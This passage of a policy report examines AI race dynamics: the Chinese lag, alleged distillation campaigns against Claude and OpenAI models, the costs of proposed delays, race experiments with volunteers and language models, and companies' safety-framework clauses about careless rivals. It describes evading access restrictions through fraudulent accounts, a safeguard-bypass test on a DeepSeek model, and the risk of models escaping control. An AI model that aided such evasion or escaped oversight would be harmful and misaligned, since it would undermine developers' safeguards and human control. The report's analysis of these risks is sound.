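Now suppose half of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader. If the copying ends as soon as the leader stops, the follower makes only 1.5 months of progress and the lead falls to 4.5 months. But the copying is more likely to slow gradually as the gap closes, as in Gan's model. If the copying slows in proportion to the gap, the follower makes about 2.7 months of progress and the lead falls to about 3.3 months.

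| What the follower does | Its progress during the stop | Lead after the stop | Lead a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 3.0 months | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
| Copies for half its progress, and copying ends at once | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Copies for half its progress, and copying tails off | 2.7 months | 3.3 months | 5.0 months |

The last column assumes the leader returns to full speed. In the third row, the follower is now closer and has less to copy, so it progresses more slowly than the leader and much of the old gap returns. Copying does little to protect the lead during a short stop, but it can make the loss temporary. If the follower does not depend on the leader, the loss is permanent unless the leader later speeds up.

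A leader can also reduce copying without slowing its research by keeping a new model to itself. Qi wrote that American companies are now trying to limit the spread of their capabilities, which forces followers to rely more on their own models, data and methods. The lead could then grow, but followers would also depend less on the leader, so a later American slowdown would slow them less.

### The evidence for copying

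American companies have made detailed allegations about distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China and said the companies had gone through resellers.

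Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other businesses. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, and MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic is right about who was responsible, at least one follower was watching the leader's releases closely.

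OpenAI made a similar allegation to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Just Security reported that, according to OpenAI, DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs. Anthropic later accused operators linked to Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, of a larger campaign. According to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the American policy organisation SCSP, the campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

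Anthropic's February post contains no reply from the three companies. SCSP mentions a denial by Alibaba, but of a separate allegation about chip supply. Anthropic's *2028* cites some people in China who acknowledge the practice, including a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese laboratories use distillation as a shortcut to avoid investing in their own data. Their statements support the claim that copying is common, but don't confirm the charge against any particular company.

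The numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and supports tighter export controls on chips. SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified them. They also don't measure how much the Chinese models improved as a result. MiniMax had more than 80 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, but that doesn't mean it learned 80 times as much.

Benchmark scores can't settle the question either. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* found that the scores of leading Chinese laboratories had risen faster than those of American ones since the autumn of 2025, and gave distillation as a possible reason. But the scores may also have risen faster because catching up is easier than going first, or because developers trained their models for the best-known tests. SCSP also credits Chinese engineers with real advances of their own. Copying goes in the other direction too.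 In *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, Hsiao (2026) reported that American developers have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

Anthropic used the allegations to argue for protecting the American lead, writing that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. If they do, the case against slowing down is weaker, because China might not keep advancing at full speed if the United States slowed down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argued in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal.

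Copying also bears on the carelessness step. A follower can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards, and Anthropic thinks distilled models are unlikely to keep those safeguards. Anthropic's *2028* cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models, when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards. This is good evidence that the DeepSeek model had weaker protection against misuse, but it doesn't show how carefully DeepSeek would handle a system that might escape human control.

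### What the proposed delays would cost

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effects of these measures.

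The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Research continues in the meantime, so the company can still develop better methods and use them when the training run begins. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated how long those capabilities would be postponed.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model. Lifland estimated how much it would delay two milestones: an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and can fully automate their work, and an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar jobs. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the first milestone would come about two weeks later and the second about four weeks later. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei has suggested for a law, the delays would be about two months for the first and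 3.5 to 5 months for the second.

These are medians of very wide ranges. For the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumed that it would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. The delay would be shorter if companies could use small improvements immediately.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the project's model separately to estimate the delay to a later milestone, superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is modest because researchers can keep working with the last model they were allowed to use, which is only slightly weaker. These results don't independently confirm Lifland's, since both depend on the same model of how AI speeds up research.

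Limiting the resources for research could have a much larger effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, considered a company that uses 64% of its computing power for research to improve AI capabilities. They estimated that capping this share at 15% would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, by about a year.

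These comparisons assume a five-month lead, roughly the backward-looking estimate for July, and, pessimistically, a follower that doesn't slow down at all. The six-week pretraining delay would use up less than 2% of the lead. The 14-day wait would leave a lead of about four months by the second milestone. The longer wait would leave six weeks at most, and perhaps nothing. Under the 15% cap, the follower would be about seven months ahead.

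A delay of two or three days therefore gives rivals little chance to catch up, but it also gives safety researchers little extra time. An early delay may still be useful if, for example, a company spends the six weeks fixing its security before it has a more dangerous model to protect. Lifland also saw some value in practising the waiting period before it matters more.

### Is the lead long enough to spend?

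Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities. Gould and Bostock concluded that the waiting periods would not provide that much time. A lead of several months can't provide it either if the follower keeps its current pace.

Anthropic would first lengthen the lead. *2028* argues that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling, restricting Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres and preventing distillation. It also warns that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without adequate testing, and governments would be reluctant to regulate them. This fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. On this view, using up the lead too early could make everyone less careful later, when the systems are more dangerous.

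Parrack thinks the United States is already in a position to slow down, because its advantage in computing power matters more than a few months' lead in research. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. An American laboratory that had lost its whole lead could therefore match the Chinese laboratory's speed with about 29% of its computing power and use the rest for safety and security. At full speed, it could instead regain three months of lead in a little over three months.

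Parrack also argued that a slower pace might lose less time than expected, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A lead is of little use if a rival can steal the model's weights overnight, so time spent on security would protect whatever lead remained.

The past few years don't fit easily with the estimate that American research could be almost twice as fast. A large, lasting advantage in research speed should have steadily widened the American lead, but Chinese models have stayed within 14 months of the frontier since 2023. Copying could explain this, in which case preventing it matters more than moving faster. Computing power may also speed up research more now than it did then, because AI systems do more of the work. Parrack's argument depends on export controls continuing to work, and it would be weaker if China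 pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate.

A lead in AI models may not decide who wins the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one or two years behind America's and using smuggled chips and stolen advances to keep the gap from growing to four or five. China would try to win by putting its weaker AI into robots, drones and weapons faster than the United States does. Against that strategy, a US lead that was a few months shorter would matter less than being slow to put the best models to use.

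The August 2026 essay *America First* raised the possibility that the United States could slow AI progress alone, since no other country can produce a frontier model. Lifland doubts that this would be enough. Lifland expects that developers would need many years to make the risks very small, and thinks the American lead is "nowhere near that long". An agreement with China is therefore necessary in Lifland's view, but the United States should pause as soon as possible without waiting for one, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume work as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the United States tried to slow China down.

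## Experiments with people in simulated AI races

Models of AI races predict what developers would do if they understood their payoffs and acted on them. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han paid volunteers to race each other online to find out what people actually do. Han earlier co-wrote *To regulate or not*, which presents the model in which developers copy whoever is doing well.

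### How the race worked

Each volunteer ran a company that was competing with one other company for "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time and then saw the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points in that round, whatever the competitor chose. Each cell below gives A's points for the round and then B's.

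| | B plays Safe | B plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A plays Safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| A plays Unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20% chance of ending, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The company with the most steps won 100 points, and tied companies got 50 each.

At the end of the race, a winner that had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which it had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner that had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser faced no such risk and kept its small earnings.

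The average earnings of players who never change course show what was at stake:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10%, choosing Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the payoffs form a trust game, so each player does best by matching the other's choice.

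But a company can also play Unsafe just once, which is enough to beat a rival that always plays Safe by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 60%, that company would have less than a 7% chance of a setback and would average about 103 points, compared with 59 if it always played Safe. Cooperation in a trust game is therefore harder to sustain when a tiny lead wins the whole prize.

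### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting the data. They expected that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk would predict how they played. The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards.

Neither prediction held. Players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. To measure attitudes to risk, the experimenters had asked everyone before the race to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. People who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to play Unsafe.

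After seeing the first results, Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a 10% maximum risk. Its members played Unsafe 64% of the time, but this is weak evidence that lower risk made people bolder. About 69% of them were from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the difference in Unsafe play was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

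The more interesting results came from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their competitor had done so in the previous round. For players who had just played Safe themselves, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an Unsafe move by the competitor as after a Safe one (coefficient 0.607). The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if such a player had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move, the chance after an Unsafe move would be about 65%.

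The size of the effect is uncertain. A second analysis allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race. In that analysis, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result fell just short of statistical significance. Neither analysis can prove that one player's move caused the other's, because both players were reacting to everything earlier in the race.

Players who were behind also tended to play Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. After a round in which both had played Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. Fernández Domingos and Han named their paper after this result, but it is less secure than the one about copying. It was only just statistically significant, and it stopped being significant when they left each player's first-round choice out of the analysis. Among players who had just played Unsafe,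 those further ahead were if anything slightly more likely to do so again. Winners also played Unsafe more often than losers, which is unsurprising because Unsafe moves are how players get ahead in the game.

### Restraint that a rival returns

In this experiment, a player's carelessness depended partly on what the other player did, whereas people who argue against slowing down usually treat a rival's carelessness as fixed. The results support one of their worries, because careful players became more careless when their rival was careless. But players who saw restraint were also more likely to show it themselves.

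In the earlier example of a lone slowdown, the rival's risk was 30% and the break-even point was a 52% chance of the rival winning. If the rival responded with some restraint of its own, cutting its risk in the same proportion as the fall from 65% to 50% above, its risk would drop to about 23% and the break-even point would rise to about 72%. Nobody knows whether an AI company would respond as strongly as these volunteers did.

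Developers can reciprocate a rival's restraint only if they can see it. The volunteers saw each other's choice after every round, whereas an AI company knows much less about how carefully its competitors test their models. A delayed release is easier to notice, but the reason for it may be unclear. A developer that slows down alone also falls behind, and if being behind makes people take risks, it may abandon its restraint before its rivals can respond.

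### Why always playing Safe does badly

To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four strategies:

- Always Safe never plays Unsafe.
- Always Unsafe never plays Safe.
- Conditionally Safe starts with Safe and then copies the other player's last move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe starts with Unsafe and then copies the other player's last move.

In the model, players tend to switch to strategies that earn more. When they switch readily, Always Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60%, and Conditionally Safe at 90%. Always Safe never takes over, because a player who opens with one Unsafe move can beat it by half a step.

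Conditionally Safe does well at 90% because it always finishes second to a rival that always plays Unsafe. It falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up. In second place it can't suffer a setback, so only the rival faces that danger. Finishing second wouldn't help in an AI catastrophe that harms the loser as well.

The model predicts almost entirely Unsafe play at 60% and almost none at 90%, but the volunteers behaved the same way in both groups. The model came closer to their behaviour only when Fernández Domingos and Han assumed that earnings had little influence on which strategies people adopted and that people often tried strategies at random. The researchers had also chosen the strategies after looking at the data. The model therefore shows how copying could persist in a race, but it isn't independent evidence that copying caused the results.

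### From volunteers to AI companies

The prize was worth £2, and no one could earn a bonus of more than £5 in the whole session. An executive deciding whether to delay a model has far more to lose and must answer to investors, employees and a government. No race had more than two players, and they could not talk to each other, make an agreement or call on a regulator.

The risk was private, so a setback affected only the company that suffered it. The experiment therefore can't test the harm step of the argument, which is about danger to everyone. Sharing the risk might make people more careful, or it might make them race harder to keep a careless rival from winning. Every volunteer also had a competitor, so the experiment can't show how often they would have played Unsafe without one. Han received funding for the research from the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023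 pause letter.

Older experiments on contests partly support the result about falling behind. According to Fernández Domingos and Han's review, people often take bigger risks when they have little chance of winning, when a gamble could improve their rank, or when the winner takes most of the prize. The effect varies with the contest's rules and the player's current rank, gender and past wins or losses. Most of those experiments did not involve a repeated race in which risky moves both sped up progress and added to the accumulated danger. They make it more plausible that a laggard will gamble, but they don't show how a laggard responds when the leader slows down.

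### A board game about the AI race

Simulation games give players more choices than a two-button experiment. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play the governments of countries such as the United States and China, and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A typical game has four teams and takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, one of the game's creators, said that attempts to make it much shorter had not worked. The creators also made an online version but found the board game more instructive.

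One lesson Axios drew was that AI could develop along "wildly diverging paths". A game like this can help officials notice options and dangers they had overlooked. It is less useful for predicting whether a lone slowdown would backfire, because so much changes from one game to the next. To test that, the organisers would have to run many games that differed only in whether one team slowed down.

### Language models as players

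Researchers can run thousands of races cheaply by using language models in place of people. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humans Are More Diverse*, using the game from Fernández Domingos and Han, who both worked on the new study too. Each of seven models played against copies of itself, with the same three levels of maximum risk.

The models varied widely in how often they played Unsafe. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human average of 56%, and Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Each model mostly showed a narrow set of play patterns, whereas the human players used nearly the whole range. Claude Opus 5 responded much more sharply to risk than people did, playing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never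 when it was 90%.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe between 16% and 27% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano between 84% and 87%, and neither rate rose steadily with the number of players. But adding players also changed the payoffs, so these races don't isolate the effect of having more rivals.

In those larger races, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe more often when it was last (33% of the time) than when it was leading or tied for the lead (20%). The pattern reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk, with Unsafe played 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. As in the human races, frequent Unsafe moves may simply have put a player in the lead.

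Changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the most daring raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points among the models given the full range of descriptions. The results of a race between language models can therefore reflect the prompt more than the competition.

A model may also recall the rules without keeping track of the race. Pham and colleagues quizzed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly 17% of the time. The larger models may do better, but recalling the rules doesn't show that they understand the game.

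An earlier experiment by Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, also gave inconsistent results. GPT-4o and Mistral Large played a developer, a regulator and a user in a game about regulation, where the developer had no competitor. In some games, users could base their trust on the regulator's reputation. With GPT-4o in all three roles, this encouraged trust and safe development in one-off games, but with Mistral Large it led to low trust.

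*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on a wider set of dilemmas, each of which they faced only once. In one, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment, while a rival country faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment. Across 490 such prisoner's dilemmas, the models cooperated 47% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5.

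In the trust games, the average rose only to 57%. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 59% of the prisoner's dilemmas but only 31% of the trust games. So players may fail to hold back together even when none of them has a reason to exploit a cautious rival. Cobben and colleagues also tried five changes to the games, including ways to communicate or make commitments, none of which Fernández Domingos and Han's volunteers had. Mediation worked best, improving the results by up to 31%.

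## What AI companies' safety policies say about careless rivals

At least six AI developers have safety policies that allow for, or hint at, comparing their own models' risks with those of competitors' models. These policies, called safety frameworks, describe the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and the safeguards it will apply to models that have them. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) named the six as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, out of thirteen organisations that had published a framework by October 2025. The researchers work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in London.

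### From an emergency exception to the general rule

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company named the safeguards it would need for each level of dangerous capability and promised to pause if a model was going to reach a level before those safeguards were ready.

Under the original policy, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to prevent it. Anthropic would do this only in consultation with government authorities.

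In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception, which had covered only bad actors on the verge of causing a catastrophe. It now applied to any rival that had reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would add only a little risk. If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this an "escape clause" and note that Anthropic put it in a footnote.

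Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and dropped the implied promise to pause. In the introduction to the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it justified the change by arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and more careful companies would be unable to continue their safety work.

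That sentence contains the first four steps of the argument, but as a forecast. Anthropic wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. On the fifth step, Anthropic was more hopeful than Ackman was in 2023. It thought the best solution was probably for outside bodies to oversee all the relevant frontier developers, but said it could not by itself commit to industry-wide standards.

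The reasoning had also changed since 2024. The escape clause was based on the idea that Anthropic's strong safeguards would achieve little if a rival had weak ones. Version 3.0 is based on the idea that a pause could make the world less safe. The second claim needs more evidence because it requires showing that a pause could do harm, not just that it would fail to help.

Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic's starting point has changed. Under the old policy, the company began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Under the new one, it begins with weaker commitments and adds to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing, because it previously had a reason to keep the stronger safeguards in that situation and now can proceed with the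 weaker commitments.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and still promises, whatever its rivals do, to maintain those that protect against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. These include filters on dangerous requests, limits on who can get exemptions from the filters, and security against theft. But the old policy would also have required Anthropic to protect model weights from state-level thieves once its models reached higher levels of capability. The new policy makes this a recommendation for the industry instead.

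The argument that delay may give careless rivals an opening applies poorly to this kind of security, because a developer that fails to protect its weights may give those rivals the model itself. If Anthropic has a more capable model than anyone else, better security helps to keep a less careful developer from catching up, even if no other company improves its security. Security still takes time and money, so it can slow the company down.

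### When Anthropic promises to delay

An appendix to version 3.0 describes three situations in which Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. It promises to delay in two of them.

| Situation | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will have one soon | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, with delays as needed until the lead is no longer significant |
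| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Overall risk reduction at least as good as theirs, with delays as needed |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

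Each of Anthropic's promises to delay covers a case where slowing down would not hand AI to less careful developers. One applies when Anthropic has a clear lead and can wait without losing it. The other applies when all its serious competitors are careful, so the developers that might overtake it are not careless.

Neither promise covers a close race in which only some developers are careful. The leading American companies are so close that Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor was about to catch up. A single competitor without strong safeguards would also release Anthropic from its promise to match the careful ones. Even a company in the lead could delay, see its lead shrink, and resume work with the risk still uncontained.

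Anthropic acknowledged in the appendix that it will often not know enough to tell which situation applies. It hopes companies will demonstrate their precautions openly, so that conditional promises like these can prevent a race to the bottom. The upleveling promise is a modest attempt at a race to the top, in which rivals feel pressure to match the precautions they see one company take.

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, includes the same three situations and a passage, first added in April, in which the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Anthropic (2026) described the April change as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. The addition doesn't restore the old commitment, because it doesn't promise a pause.

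The July revision also affects when the two promises to delay apply. Anthropic now counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If extra computing power and better methods together brought a ninefold gain in a normal year, they would bring an 81-fold gain in a year at double speed.

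Anthropic specified that a steady or slowing rate of progress would not meet the second test, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that such a trend might continue without accelerating. The company could therefore rely heavily on AI for its research without triggering either promise, as long as the models could not yet replace its researchers.

### OpenAI's conditions and Google DeepMind's changing wording

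In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability and without comparable safeguards. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, such as a terrorist attack with a known biological agent, while a Critical capability creates a new kind of threat. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

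Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI would have to "rigorously confirm" what the rival had done, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to back that up.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival laboratory had already released a similar one. The clause does leave that possibility open, but a rival's release is not enough by itself. OpenAI's conditions also require it to remain more careful than the least careful developer, though that standard could be very low if that developer has almost no safeguards.

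Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses whether the safeguards for each release are sufficient, and one factor it considers is the existing risk from other companies' models. The requirement for a public announcement does not apply to this ordinary assessment, so a rival's model may be able to influence what the committee accepts as sufficient without OpenAI ever invoking the clause.

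In May 2026, OpenAI announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on complying with Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The section on accepting risks in the *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to the scale and probability of harm and to the company's safeguards, but it doesn't list rivals' conduct as a reason to accept more risk.

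On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to combine its safeguards across training and release. The announcement did not mention the competitor clause. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI judged for the first time that one of its models had reached the Critical level, in cybersecurity, and said the model required stronger safeguards.

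Google DeepMind has changed its wording more often. Its original framework, from May 2024, did not mention competitors' safeguards. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. According to Williams and colleagues, it removed that line in September 2025.

The September version keeps a milder form of the idea. Google DeepMind wrote that some precautions would protect society only if all the relevant organisations provided similar protection. It also said it might adjust the security of a model that was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. The February wording made Google DeepMind's conduct depend on its rivals, but most of the September wording is about how little one company can achieve alone. A company could believe that and still take the precautions.

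### How marginal risk works

These clauses rely on the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a baseline. The baseline can be a world without AI, the models of an earlier year or, as here, the models that competitors have already released.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival has released a model with weak safeguards, and that each year there is a 2% chance that someone will use it to cause a catastrophe. A second company has an equally capable model. If it were the only such model in the world and had weak safeguards, it would also carry a 2% risk. But most potential attackers can already use the rival's model, so releasing the second one with weak safeguards raises the total risk only from 2% to 2.1%. The second model's absolute risk is 2%, while its marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points.

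OpenAI reasoned this way when it wrote that a careless release elsewhere could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk". In the example, the second company's strong safeguards would prevent at most a twentieth of the total risk. If they took a lot of time or money, the company might reasonably ask whether those resources could do more good elsewhere. Williams and colleagues also suspect that companies worry about losing ground to competitors with cheaper safeguards, although they did not find this reason in any of the frameworks they reviewed. Anthropic gave this reason four months later.

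### GovAI's objections

A company can easily be wrong about the baseline. It may overestimate what a rival's model can do, particularly if it relies on the rival's publicity, or it may not know about safeguards the rival keeps secret. Williams and colleagues pointed out that companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had established whether the model needed them.

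In the example above, suppose the rival's model carries a risk of 0.5%, and the second company mistakenly thinks it is 2%. If the company releases its own model with weak safeguards, the total risk rises to at least 2%. The increase is at least 1.5 percentage points, or fifteen times what the company expected.

Even with an accurate baseline, the extra risk is small only if attackers know about the rival's model and can easily switch to it. They may instead use a more famous product, or one they already have. An attacker can also get more from two models with different strengths than from either alone.

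Some harms also grow with the number of users. Suppose weak safeguards cause one user in a million to come to serious harm each year by following bad health advice. A rival with 50 million users then causes 50 such cases a year. If a company with 100 million users adopts the same safeguards, it causes another 100 on top of the rival's 50. Williams and colleagues made the same point about models that assist suicide attempts.

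The case for matching a rival is even weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second model with the same chance nearly doubles the risk. Escaped models might also exchange code or strategies. The marginal-risk argument therefore fits deliberate misuse, where one dangerous tool can substitute for another, better than it fits accidents and loss of control.

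Small increases in risk can also add up. If seven companies in turn each raise the total risk by a tenth, it almost doubles, although each could call its own contribution small. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next company. GovAI's researchers also worried that one careless company could give all the others grounds to lower their safeguards at once.

One of the frameworks that Williams and colleagues reviewed, Meta's version of February 2025, might even allow every company to avoid responsibility. It counted a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". Taken literally, this would exclude two equally dangerous models, because either could cause the catastrophe without the other. The reviewers found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

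Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues described a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would still hold all five liable. The researchers also doubted that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

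These objections show that a company can't infer from a rival's carelessness alone that its own would be harmless, though they don't show that one company's safeguards always make a large difference. Anthropic partly accounted for this problem in version 3.0. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company must report what it knows about their capabilities and safeguards, and what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. The company must also say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

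### The dispute over version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that.

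Part of the defence was that the old policy had given Anthropic's staff an incentive to convince themselves that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky also said that political support for slowing AI when necessary had fallen well short of what supporters of such policies had hoped. They had expected voluntary commitments to build agreement and lead to regulation that would bind everyone.

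Critics responded in the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One said that Anthropic employees had described the policy as a binding commitment more than a dozen times. Another called the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise" and said that people had made career decisions because of that promise. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this but was surprised by how few specific examples people had given. Karnofsky also argued that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically.

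The escape clause partly supports Karnofsky, because anyone who read the footnote could see that the commitment had conditions. But the clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards only if another developer had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. By Anthropic's own account, that had not happened when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it did not invoke the clause. The better defence is that the company had reserved the right to change anything in the policy, but then the original promise was much weaker than many people had believed.

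If the race is a trust game, a loss of trust could make a joint slowdown harder. Rivals can't put much confidence in a pledge that a company can withdraw before anyone has tested it. A company that honestly says it won't pause alone gives rivals better information, but that would hardly encourage them to hold back.

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A real pause would also have been a credible warning to the public, whereas a report in which Anthropic admitted to high risk but justified a release would attract less attention. But they had never thought a pause very likely. They preferred an openly weaker policy to one that Anthropic would abandon under pressure, or one with an escape clause that would tempt it to understate the risk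 it was adding.

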